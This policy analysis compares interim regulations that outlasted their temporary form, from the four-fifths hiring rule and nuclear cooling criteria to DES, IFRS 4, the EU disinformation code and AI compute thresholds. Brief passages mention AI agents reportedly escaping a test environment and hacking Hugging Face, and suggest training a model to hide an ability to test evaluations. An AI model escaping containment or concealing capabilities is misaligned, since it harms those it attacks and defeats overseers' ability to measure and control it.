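The four-fifths rule is flawed as a statistical test because it ignores the number of applicants. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact (2004)*, an analysis in a personnel research journal, describes the rule as direct and intuitively appealing but identifies many ambiguities in its definition and use. The invented results below show how the ratio and a significance test can disagree. Each row compares two groups of equal size.

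| Applicants in each group | Pass rates | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | Yes | Easily |
| 10,000 | 50% and 42% | 0.84 | No | Almost certainly not |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48.5% | 0.97 | No | Probably not |
| 1,000 | 98% and 90% | 0.92 | No | Almost certainly not |

With ten applicants in each group, five pass from one and three from the other. The ratio of pass rates is 0.60, well below the 0.80 threshold, but if the test treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would still occur about 65 per cent of the time. One more pass in the second group would raise the ratio to 0.80. With 10,000 applicants in each group, a gap of eight percentage points is far too large to be luck, but the rule does not flag it, even though the employer would turn away 800 more people from one group than from the other.

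The last row shows that the rule's result also depends on whether one counts the people who pass or the people who fail. The guidelines count those who pass. Pass rates of 90 and 98 per cent look nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.92, but the failure rates are 10 and 2 per cent, so members of the first group are five times as likely to fail.

An investigator needs both the ratio, which gives a rough idea of how big the difference is, and a significance test, which shows whether the difference is likely to be real. In the third row, a difference of 1.5 percentage points is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only because there are so many applicants. An agency that relied on significance alone would investigate almost every large employer.

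### From paper tests to AI hiring tools

Many employers now use software to score CVs, rank candidates or assess recorded interviews. This software can process far more applicants than any single paper test, which makes the second and third rows of the table more typical. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, explained how existing law might apply to these tools. It treated the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb that is not always appropriate, and suggested that employers ask the vendor whether it had relied on that rule or on statistical significance. The EEOC removed the document from its website in early 2025.

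An old rule can still be useful for a new technology. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the important issue for any screening device, from a written exam to a machine-scored CV, is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it issued the AI guidance and is defending that approach. The argument is persuasive for the general duty in Title VII but much weaker for the number 0.80, which had no special connection with job performance even in 1978.

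The federal 0.80 threshold spread because it is easy for managers to check and for vendors to advertise. New York City, which has enforced audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, requires employers to publish an "impact ratio" that divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The city set no pass mark, but anyone who knows the federal rule will look for 0.80. Software, audits and local law now use a calculation that federal agencies introduced as a rough screen.

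The three-part test gives different results for the written rule and for the way people use it. The written rule still works reasonably well as a first screen, and the guidelines have always let investigators use a better method by considering statistical significance. But the habit of treating 0.80 as a pass mark may be locked in. Changing the federal text might not change that habit, because a vendor that advertises a ratio of 0.84 has little reason to volunteer that the gap is statistically significant, and a customer comparing products will prefer one familiar number to a page of statistics.

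The text was also hard to change because it belonged to four agencies, and a revision by one would have broken up the uniform principles that the guidelines were meant to provide. Many employers had an interest in keeping it too. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the guidelines gave them a safe harbour, because an employer that had validated its test by the agencies' method knew how to defend it in court.

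### The attempt to withdraw the guidelines

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines were unlawful. It reached this conclusion on constitutional grounds, and the guidelines' statistical faults played almost no part. The office argued that holding employers liable for unequal results, without regard to their likely intent, pushes them to make decisions by race to protect themselves. It also objected to the burden of validation, the study an employer carries out to show that a test is job-related, and counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of study. In its view, ordinary hiring tests are presumptively job-related, and only an irrational or arbitrary practice should create liability.

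This was advice from government lawyers, and National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) cautions employers against reading it as more than an opinion. Agencies still acted on it. The OPM (2026), which sets personnel rules for the federal civil service, deleted the guidelines from its regulations and invited comments afterwards. The change took effect on 31 July and should have little practical effect on private employers, according to the law firm NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).

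The EEOC's own plan to withdraw the uniform guidelines matters more. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the plan to the White House for review. The EEOC said its action would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines, and the Labor Department's copy was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-June. The guidelines may therefore apply in some agencies and not in others, at least for a time.

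A withdrawal would leave employers with less help in complying with Title VII, which would still prohibit hiring practices with an unjustified adverse impact. Rejected applicants and state agencies could still sue. National Law Review considers it an open question whether courts will keep using the guidelines' validation principles if the EEOC drops them. The agencies have not offered a better screening ratio to replace four-fifths, so vendors and auditors will probably keep using it.

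## Temporary and early rules that were revised or replaced

No agency has replaced the four-fifths ratio with a better one, but regulators and standards bodies revised or replaced four other early rules: a method for checking the emergency cooling of nuclear reactors, an American encryption standard, an accounting standard for insurers and the EU's code on disinformation. The reactor rule most resembles a model evaluation because it told companies both how safe a dangerous technology had to be and how to work out whether it was that safe.

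### Emergency cooling of nuclear reactors

In most power reactors, water carries heat away from the core. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the fuel keeps giving off heat even after the chain reaction stops, and the metal tubes around it (the cladding) can turn brittle and shatter. To prevent this, an emergency core cooling system floods the core with more water. Nobody can test the system by breaking the main pipe of a working power plant, so companies use a computer model to calculate how hot the cladding would get. The regulator had to decide what temperature to allow and which calculations to trust.

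The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the US regulator, issued four interim criteria on 29 June 1971 and applied them at once. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth, Petitioners, v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), a federal appeals court ruling, reproduces them:

1. The calculated temperature of the cladding must not exceed 2,300°F (1,260°C).
2. No more than 1 per cent of the cladding may react chemically with water or steam.
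3. The cladding must cool down before it becomes too brittle and while water can still flow through the core.
4. The system must go on removing heat for as long as the radioactive material requires.

The AEC said it had based the temperature limit on the available data about brittleness and might revise the limit after further experiments. It also described several acceptable calculation models but let companies propose others for case-by-case review.

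Five months later the AEC opened a hearing on whether to make the criteria permanent. The hearing produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and the AEC announced its decision on 28 December 1973. The final rule kept three of the four criteria with changes of wording, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and made the main features of the calculation compulsory in an annex known as Appendix K. Appendix K combined many pessimistic assumptions so that mistakes would tend to fall on the safe side. For example, the calculation had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, to allow for measurement error, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999), which took over from the AEC in 1975.

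The interim criteria lasted only two and a half years, but the permanent rule that replaced them was stricter about method. In 1971 a company could propose its own model, but from 1974 that model had to include the features specified in Appendix K. Something similar could happen to AI model evaluation if a harmonised standard required a protocol that the EU code gives only as an example.

During the hearing, Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth asked the AEC to shut down twenty reactors or cut their power, citing some witnesses' criticism of the interim criteria. The AEC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision. The judges reasoned that if an agency had to close plants whenever it heard testimony against them, it could never consider stricter rules without calling its earlier work into question. The ruling made it safer for the regulator to reopen a rule, but it also let reactors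 run under disputed criteria in the meantime.

By the 1980s, research had shown that Appendix K greatly overestimated how hot the cladding would get. As a result, some plants were running at less power than they could safely produce. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC announced that companies could use a realistic calculation instead. They had to compare their model with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits. The NRC accepted 95% as high enough. The cladding temperature limit stayed at 2,200°F.

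Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Appendix K calculation for a plant gives 2,150°F, while a realistic model gives a best estimate of 1,600°F and a 95th percentile of 1,850°F. The plant's margin below the 2,200°F limit is 50 degrees under the old method and 350 under the new one, although the reactor has not changed. The operator could use some of that margin to raise the power.

The change was worth a lot of money. The NRC estimated that a 5 per cent increase in power would save between $18 million and $127 million, depending on the plant. It expected to review three or four new general models, at about one staff year each. Nineteen commenters from the nuclear industry supported the proposal. A better test for AI models may well cost developers more than the old one, and the regulator would then have to revise the rule without developers' support.

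One commenter objected that the NRC was acting only to save money and that there was nothing wrong with a large safety margin. The NRC replied that the margins had made sense in 1974, when nobody knew much about how the cooling systems would perform, and that the remaining ones were adequate. This answer seems fair, given how much research supported it. But the NRC also conceded that the method for estimating uncertainty was new and had not been completely demonstrated, and some reviewers doubted that it could be. The NRC went ahead anyway, keeping the old temperature limit as a safeguard.

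It also kept Appendix K. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had asked whether to phase out the old method after some years, and 17 of the 21 commenters who addressed the question wanted to keep it indefinitely. Several said it would be unfair to make a plant pay for a new analysis that brought the plant no benefit. More than a decade later, most evaluations still relied on Appendix K, according to the NRC. The cooling rule was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*.

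Keeping an outdated method was tolerable here because its errors overstated the danger of reactors, and the main harm was lost electricity. An outdated test for AI models is more likely to miss a new danger and make a model look safer than it is, so a regulator couldn't use the same argument to keep it.

Appendix K did err in the dangerous direction in one respect, by listing as acceptable the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula that turned out to overestimate how well the fuel would shed heat under some conditions. The NRC barred new models from using the formula under those conditions, but let companies keep it in models it had already approved, because the pessimistic assumptions elsewhere more than made up for the error. The exemption had no end date, but it ended if a company changed its model in a way that lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more.

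The 1988 rule also required companies to report errors in their models, within 30 days if the errors changed the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F and once a year if they were smaller. Companies had to add up the sizes of the errors without letting them cancel out, so one error that raised the result by 40°F and another that lowered it by 35°F counted as 75°F, not 5°F. One commenter wanted to count only the net effect, but the NRC refused because large errors are a reason to distrust a model even when they offset each other.

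The NRC listed acceptable realistic methods in a regulatory guide rather than in the binding rule, so new methods could be added without changing the regulation. The NRC says in the guide that a company still has to justify using a listed method for its particular plant.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) prescribed a single method, an algorithm for scrambling data with a secret key. The US government issued it in 1977 to protect its unclassified data, and banks soon adopted it too. The key was 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. An attacker could try them one by one, so the standard was bound to get weaker as computers got faster.

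Critics said from the start that the key in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was too short. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from the agency responsible, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (then the National Bureau of Standards), they were told that DES was adequate for its expected life, originally estimated at 15 years, and that the agency would review it every five years. The critics replied that some data would stay sensitive for longer than five years and that DES would be very hard to change once it was in wide use.

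NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) records that the reviews took place roughly on schedule. Its *Announcing Proposed Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS)* (2004) gives the result of the last review.

| Review completed | Result |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Renewed |
| 1987 | Renewed |
| 1993 | Renewed, with software versions now allowed |
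| 1999 | DES allowed only in existing systems; Triple DES preferred |
| 2004 | Found too weak; withdrawn in May 2005 |

Smid (2021), who led the NIST group responsible for the DES renewals, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that organisations with a lot of DES equipment tended to support renewal unless somebody could identify a major weakness. This in effect put the burden of proof on critics. There was also no approved alternative when NIST asked the public, in its *Proposed Reaffirmation of FIPS 46-1, Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1992), whether to renew, revise or withdraw the standard, since DES was the only approved method for protecting unclassified data.

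The government had another candidate in the 1990s, an algorithm called SKIPJACK with a longer key. But it kept the design secret, and the system around it stored copies of users' keys so that officials with a court order could read their messages. Manufacturers feared that foreign customers would not buy such products. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the key storage system, and demand for the system remained small.

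The reviews required NIST to ask publicly, about every five years, whether DES was still good enough. In the third review, NIST's *Revision of FIPS 46-1 DES as FIPS 46-2* warned users that the agency would consider stronger alternatives in 1998, when the algorithm would be more than twenty years old. But NIST could only choose among the options available, and it had no successor to approve in any of the first three reviews.

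In 1997 thousands of networked computers took 96 days to find a DES key in a contest run by the company RSA Laboratories. The following year the EFF, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. At 88 billion keys a second, the machine would have needed nine and a half days to try every key, but by luck it found the right one after about a quarter of the search. Officials could no longer argue that breaking DES took months and a huge network.

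NIST began looking for a successor to DES before anyone had publicly recovered a DES key, announcing its plan for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) on 2 January 1997. The 1998 break then led NIST to restrict DES to existing systems.

NIST chose the new algorithm through an open competition. It first held a public workshop on the requirements, which few academic cryptographers attended, and it held its later meetings alongside their regular conferences. Researchers from ten countries sent in 21 entries, of which 15 were complete. NIST published them and invited everyone to attack them. After two rounds it chose Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers, which became the AES in 2001. According to Smid, NIST had no money to pay for outside research and could offer only recognition to the winner and good material for papers to the other researchers.

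The competition also addressed the short key length that had undermined DES. Entries had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, so users could move to a longer key without changing the algorithm. If no entry was both safer and faster than Triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys, NIST could have adopted Triple DES instead.

A similar competition for AI evaluations would be harder to judge. A cryptographer who recovers the key has broken the cipher, but nobody knows how dangerous a frontier model is, so nobody can check directly which test is most accurate. Organisers could train a model to hide a particular ability and see which tests detect it. That would give a clear result, but only for the kinds of abilities they had thought to include.

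Triple DES also became a stopgap. In 1999 NIST expected it to provide strong protection until the AES was ready, probably in 2001. NIST (2023) still called it an "interim replacement" when announcing its withdrawal for 1 January 2024, more than 22 years after the AES was approved. NIST had meanwhile tightened the conditions for using it, and from 2017 a user could encrypt no more than 2²⁰ blocks (about 8 megabytes) with one set of keys. Triple DES remained in use after a better algorithm was available, and agencies had to stop encrypting with it because in 2019 NIST set a deadline more than four years ahead. They may still use it to read old data.

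### Insurance accounting under IFRS 4

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes accounting rules that companies in many countries use. Insurance is difficult to write rules for because a policy can run for decades. The insurer has to estimate now what it will pay out much later, usually with no market price to check the estimate against.

The IASB's predecessor began a project on insurance contracts in 1997. Many companies were due to adopt the international rules in 2005, and the IASB's *History of the project (paras. BC2-BC6C)* explains that the board could not finish the project in time. It therefore issued an interim standard, IFRS 4, in 2004. IFRS 4 made a few improvements and required insurers to disclose more about their contracts, but otherwise let them keep their national practices. It also temporarily exempted them from showing that their accounting policies were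 relevant and reliable.

The IASB said at the time that it did not want to impose large costs that could "prove to be wasted" once it finished the full standard. This was a sensible design for a stopgap. Insurers did not have to build new systems for the interim rule, so they had no new investment to defend later. They could also improve their methods in the meantime, because the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 4* allowed changes that made the accounts more relevant without making them less reliable, or more reliable without making them less relevant.

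The drawback was that investors could not easily compare insurers. FM magazine's *New IASB standard aims for consistent accounting for insurers* (2017) notes that insurers could measure similar contracts in different ways. A code that let every AI developer choose its own tests would do little to entrench any one method, but it would similarly make it hard for the AI Office to tell whether one model was more dangerous than another.

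The full standard, IFRS 17, came out in May 2017 and requires insurers to measure their obligations at current values. It was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2021, according to BDO's *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts*. The board postponed it, and it replaced the interim standard on 1 January 2023, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS 4*. By then the interim standard had applied for 18 years.

IFRS 4 served investors badly, as the IASB acknowledges, but for most of that time it does not count as locked in, because there was no finished rule to replace it with until 2017. Most of the people concerned, including insurers, agreed that they needed a common standard but disagreed about its content. The board worked on a successor throughout, whereas the American audit regulator left its interim quality control rules in place for 16 years before consulting on new ones. Even so, the board's work took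 twenty years, so an active project does not guarantee a quick replacement.

One part of IFRS 4 did have an end date. In 2016 the board allowed many insurers to put off IFRS 9, a new standard on financial instruments, so they could adopt it together with the new insurance rules, IFRS 17. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 4 BC*, which sets out the board's reasoning, discusses a "fixed expiry date" for this exemption. The board first set the date at 2021 but moved it to 2023 when it postponed IFRS 17, so the exemption's end depended on IFRS 17's schedule.

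### The EU code on disinformation

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a set of voluntary commitments by online platforms and advertisers. It is a forerunner of the EU code for AI models, which also started as a voluntary text in a new field. The Commission gave both codes a role in showing compliance with a binding law.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on the second draft of the EU code, reports that critics faulted the 2018 text for having no means of enforcement. The European Commission assessed how the text had worked and published guidance on its shortcomings in May 2021. In June 2022, 34 signatories presented a new version with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. According to the Commission, the new version added regular reports with measurable indicators, a public website for those reports and a permanent task-force to adapt the commitments as technology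 and law changed. The Commission chairs the task-force, whose members include signatories and media regulators.

In October 2024, the signatories asked the Commission to recognise the code under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, according to Hermanns of the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 13 February 2025, the Commission and a board of national regulators approved the request. The 2022 commitments carried over with more legal weight. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), full adherence "may be considered" an appropriate way for very large platforms to reduce risks as the DSA requires. From 1 July 2025, independent auditors had to check annually whether those platforms kept the commitments they had signed.

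X had already left the code in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Other large platforms stayed but dropped some of their commitments shortly before the audits began. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* reports that platforms cut their commitments by 31 per cent in early 2025. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* reports that Google and Microsoft gave up all the fact-checking measures, while Meta kept them for the time being. Google, Microsoft and TikTok withdrew from the section on political advertising. They said they banned such advertising anyway, but researchers had found users getting round the bans.

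The list of signatories does not show any of this. It had grown from 34 names in 2022 to 42 at the time of recognition, according to ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator.

The EFCSN (2025), a network of European fact-checking organisations, points out that YouTube could avoid an audit of its fact-checking commitments by leaving them in January 2025. The timing makes that motive plausible but doesn't prove it. The network also has an interest in the matter, because the code promises fact-checkers fair payment for their work. The platforms may have given up less in practice than the 31 per cent suggests. *But did they really*, an analysis of the first reports from 2023, had found them only partly compliant, and some of the data was missing or unreliable. In EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), the fact-checkers complain that some platforms had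 ignored their commitments for years before abandoning them.

Recognition has given the reports more weight. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) announced the first reports under the new status in March 2026. It is less clear that the platforms have changed how they work. *Accountability in name only* surveyed fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and found that they remained peripheral and had little insight into how platforms used their work.

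Rewriting this code was fairly quick, but it was harder to keep the companies committed to it once auditors would be checking, because each company could drop the parts it disliked. The AI Office could face the same difficulty if it proposed a more demanding evaluation for the EU code. A developer that withdrew from the code would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way, just as the platforms remain bound by the DSA.

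### Seven precedents compared

The table compares these four cases with the three long-lived ones. "Funded successor" means that someone was assigned to prepare a replacement and had the staff to do it.

| Rule | Method or outcome prescribed | Expiry date | Cost of revision | Funded successor | Permitted alternative method | Event that forced change | Years to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
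| Reactor cooling, 1971 | Both: temperature limit and calculation | None | Long research programme, then about one staff year per new model | Yes | Yes in 1971, no from 1974, yes from 1988 | None; research built up | 2.5 for the interim criteria; 15 until Appendix K became optional |
| Data Encryption Standard, 1977 | Method: one algorithm | None, but five-year reviews | Five-year competition and new equipment for users | From 1997; entrants unpaid | No in 1992; Triple DES by 1999 | Public break in 1998 sped it up | 24 to the AES; 28 to withdrawal |
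| IFRS 4, 2004 | Mostly disclosure | None for the standard | Twenty years of design work | Yes, from the start | Yes, many national practices | None; replacement planned | 18 in force |
| Disinformation code, 2018 | Mostly methods and reporting | None | About a year of negotiation | Yes, then a permanent task-force | Yes; companies chose their commitments | Critical assessment by the Commission | 4 to the new text; 7 to legal recognition |
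| Exposure limits, 1971 | Outcome: concentration in air | None | Very high: full evidence for each substance | One attempt, struck down in 1992 | Only stricter limits | None has succeeded for most limits | Most not replaced after 55 |
| Audit standards, 2003 | Method | None | Moderate: consultation, vote and SEC approval | For some standards only | No | No single event | 7 to more than 21 |
| Four-fifths rule, 1978 | Outcome: ratio of selection rates | None | High: four agencies involved | No | Yes, statistical significance | Legal opinion in 2026 | Not replaced after 48 |

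None of the seven rules had an expiry date, so the table can't show whether one would have helped. Regulators did set end dates for two related measures, with different results. NIST kept to its date for Triple DES, when the AES had been available for years, but the IASB postponed the end of its exemption because IFRS 17 was late.

The four-fifths ratio and Appendix K both stayed in common use even though the rules allowed other methods. Investigators could always use significance tests alongside the ratio, and from 1988 reactor operators could use methods other than Appendix K. Alternatives mainly help those who gain from switching, so permitting them was not enough to replace the old methods.

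The clearest difference between the revised rules and the long-lived ones is that someone was preparing a successor to the revised rules. But that work may have been a result of the decision to replace a rule rather than its cause, since an agency is more likely to pay for a successor to a rule it already means to replace. A successor can also fail, as when a court struck down the one OSHA wrote for its exposure limits.

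Seven cases are too few to separate these influences, and they are not a random sample, since we know of them because they lasted a long time or caused a dispute. A temporary rule that officials quietly replaced after two years would leave little for historians to study, so the table probably makes stopgaps look more durable than they usually are. The legal systems also differ. An American agency has to defend its evidence in court, an accounting board does not, and companies could leave the disinformation code at any time. The last column mixes full replacement with partial revision, so its figures do not show how likely a rule like the EU code is to last ten or twenty years.

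## Compute thresholds and test question banks: AI rules that outlasted their temporary form

AI rules are too new to have lasted twenty years, but two early numerical criteria have already outlasted the documents that introduced them. The American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations began as a placeholder in an executive order, and a set of pass marks for Chinese chatbots moved from a provisional technical document into a national standard.

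### The placeholder in the 2023 order

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations, above which a legal duty applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. Before training a model, a company can estimate how much computation it will use but can't be sure what it will be able to do.

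The order therefore had two stages. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined", the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also applied to computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

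The order also set a temporary rule for safety tests. Until the standards agency NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, companies were to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The rule did not commit anyone to a particular test. The computing threshold was much easier to copy because it was a single number.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the department had finished the rule. The temporary threshold had lasted as long as the order, nearly fifteen months.

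### How the number passed into state law

By then California's legislature had already borrowed the threshold for its 2024 bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. From January 2027, a state agency would have set the threshold by regulation and updated it every year. If it missed the deadline, the original definition would have stayed in effect until the agency adopted a regulation, which made the first number the default, as in the federal order.

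Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that it concentrated on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. In his veto statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he said he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

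SB 53 uses the number to define a "frontier model". Developers that reach it must publish a short transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must do more, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage).

New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a cost test of $100 million, like SB 1047. Amendments in 2026 kept the operations threshold but replaced the cost test with a revenue test, matching SB 53. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

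The compute threshold became harder to change as it moved from the 2023 executive order into California law. The Secretary of Commerce could have replaced it under the order, and a state agency could have done so under SB 1047. Changing it in SB 53 requires a new statute. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General revise the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the final law, the Department of Technology instead recommends changes to the Legislature.

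The department must do this by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page inviting public comments, sets out what it has to consider:

- whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will apply;
- whether the definition is simple to use;
- whether outsiders can check it;
- which thresholds federal law and international standards use.

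The state's list of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the duty no end date.

This review clause is much better than the EU code's because it requires a review every year, names what must be reviewed, and produces a document that anyone can use to hold the Legislature to account. But the department can only recommend changes. If it recommended a new number in January 2027 and the Legislature passed it that year in an ordinary bill, the change would not take effect until January 2028. If the Legislature ignored the recommendation, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶.

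The duty to consider other thresholds may also keep the number from changing. The department has to align its definition with any federal one, as far as this suits the purposes of SB 53. A federal drafter would naturally look at California's definition, whose number came from a federal order. New York has an interest in matching California because companies dislike applying two definitions. Each government could then cite the others as a reason to keep 10²⁶ without anyone checking whether it still picks out the right models.

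### The European threshold

The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, is a tenth of the American figure. It is less decisive than California's because, under Article 51 of the AI Act, it creates only a presumption. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

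The threshold is also easier to change. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission adopts a delegated act itself, and the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, so the threshold can change without anyone reopening the AI Act. But the Commission also decides when a change is necessary, and the article sets no deadline for considering one.

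| Measure | Threshold | Who can change it | Duty to revisit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Secretary of Commerce | Define new conditions, then update them regularly |
| California SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ and $100 million | State agency, from 2027 | New regulations every year |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Legislature | Recommendations every year from January 2027 |
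| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Commission | "When necessary" |

In 2025 the chairs of the EU code warned that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed a fixed threshold, including companies whose models are well behind the best. The AI Office would then have to spread its staff over many models that pose no unusual danger.

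### Models that advance the frontier below the threshold

A fixed threshold can also become too high. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification that the figure includes later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

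The table applies the laws to four invented models.

| Training | Total operations | Frontier model in California and New York? | Presumed systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| One run of 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| A run of 9 × 10²⁵, then 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| One run of 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

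A Claude model the size of the second model would fall under the EU's rules but would not count as a frontier model in California or New York, however capable it was. It also would not have been covered by the 2023 order's placeholder threshold or by SB 1047. The third model crosses the American threshold only because SB 53 adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run.

The effect depends on what else the developer has trained. If it has also trained the fourth model, it is a frontier developer, but its framework under SB 53 has to cover only its frontier models, and it does not have to publish a transparency report for the second. If the second model is its largest, SB 53 does not apply to the developer, even if it earns billions. Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports on its models anyway, so in its case the gap is mainly legal, but another developer could choose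 not to publish them.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. An outsider relying on them might have concluded that SB 53 covered models that it does not. This undermines an advantage usually claimed for compute thresholds, that outsiders can check them. A developer can count its own operations fairly easily, but outsiders have to estimate the number or ask the developer for it.

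Better algorithms also keep raising how capable a model can be without crossing the compute threshold. The LessWrong commenter, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that new training methods in 2026 gave about three times as much capability for the same computation. If so, a level of capability that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now take 10²⁶. With any further improvement, SB 53 would no longer cover a model at that level, though the model would be no less dangerous.

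### Whether 10²⁶ is locked in

SB 53 requires the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Kaplan's disclosure is good evidence that the 10²⁶ threshold no longer reliably identifies those models, so the first condition of the three-part test is at least partly met.

A better rule is harder to identify. California could lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover the second model in the table. The revenue test would exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, though they would still have to publish short reports. But more efficient training would eventually bring frontier models below 10²⁵ too, and cheaper computing would push a growing number of ordinary models above it.

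A regulator could measure the model itself instead. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan, who welcomed the idea, warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities. A company also learns its model's loss only during training, which is too late for SB 53's purposes.

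It is too early to say whether the third condition holds, because nobody has yet proposed a new number for SB 53 and had it blocked. The best evidence will be what the Legislature does after the department's first report. If the department recommends a change and three sessions pass without a vote, procedure or politics is probably the obstacle.

SB 53's reporting rules could make a mistaken threshold hard to notice. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. But that evidence comes from models above the threshold. If dangerous models fall below it, the state receives no reports on them and has less reason to think the threshold is wrong. Kaplan's figures became public because Anthropic chose to publish them.

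Changing the compute threshold would not close every gap either. When OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's separate reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California may now change more than the definitions. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout a model's development. If the Legislature adopted them, the compute threshold would matter less for the most basic duties.

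### China's question banks

In China, the planned formal standard did follow the stopgap. The Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require companies whose public services could sway opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. But they don't specify how many questions to ask a chatbot or what score it needs to pass.

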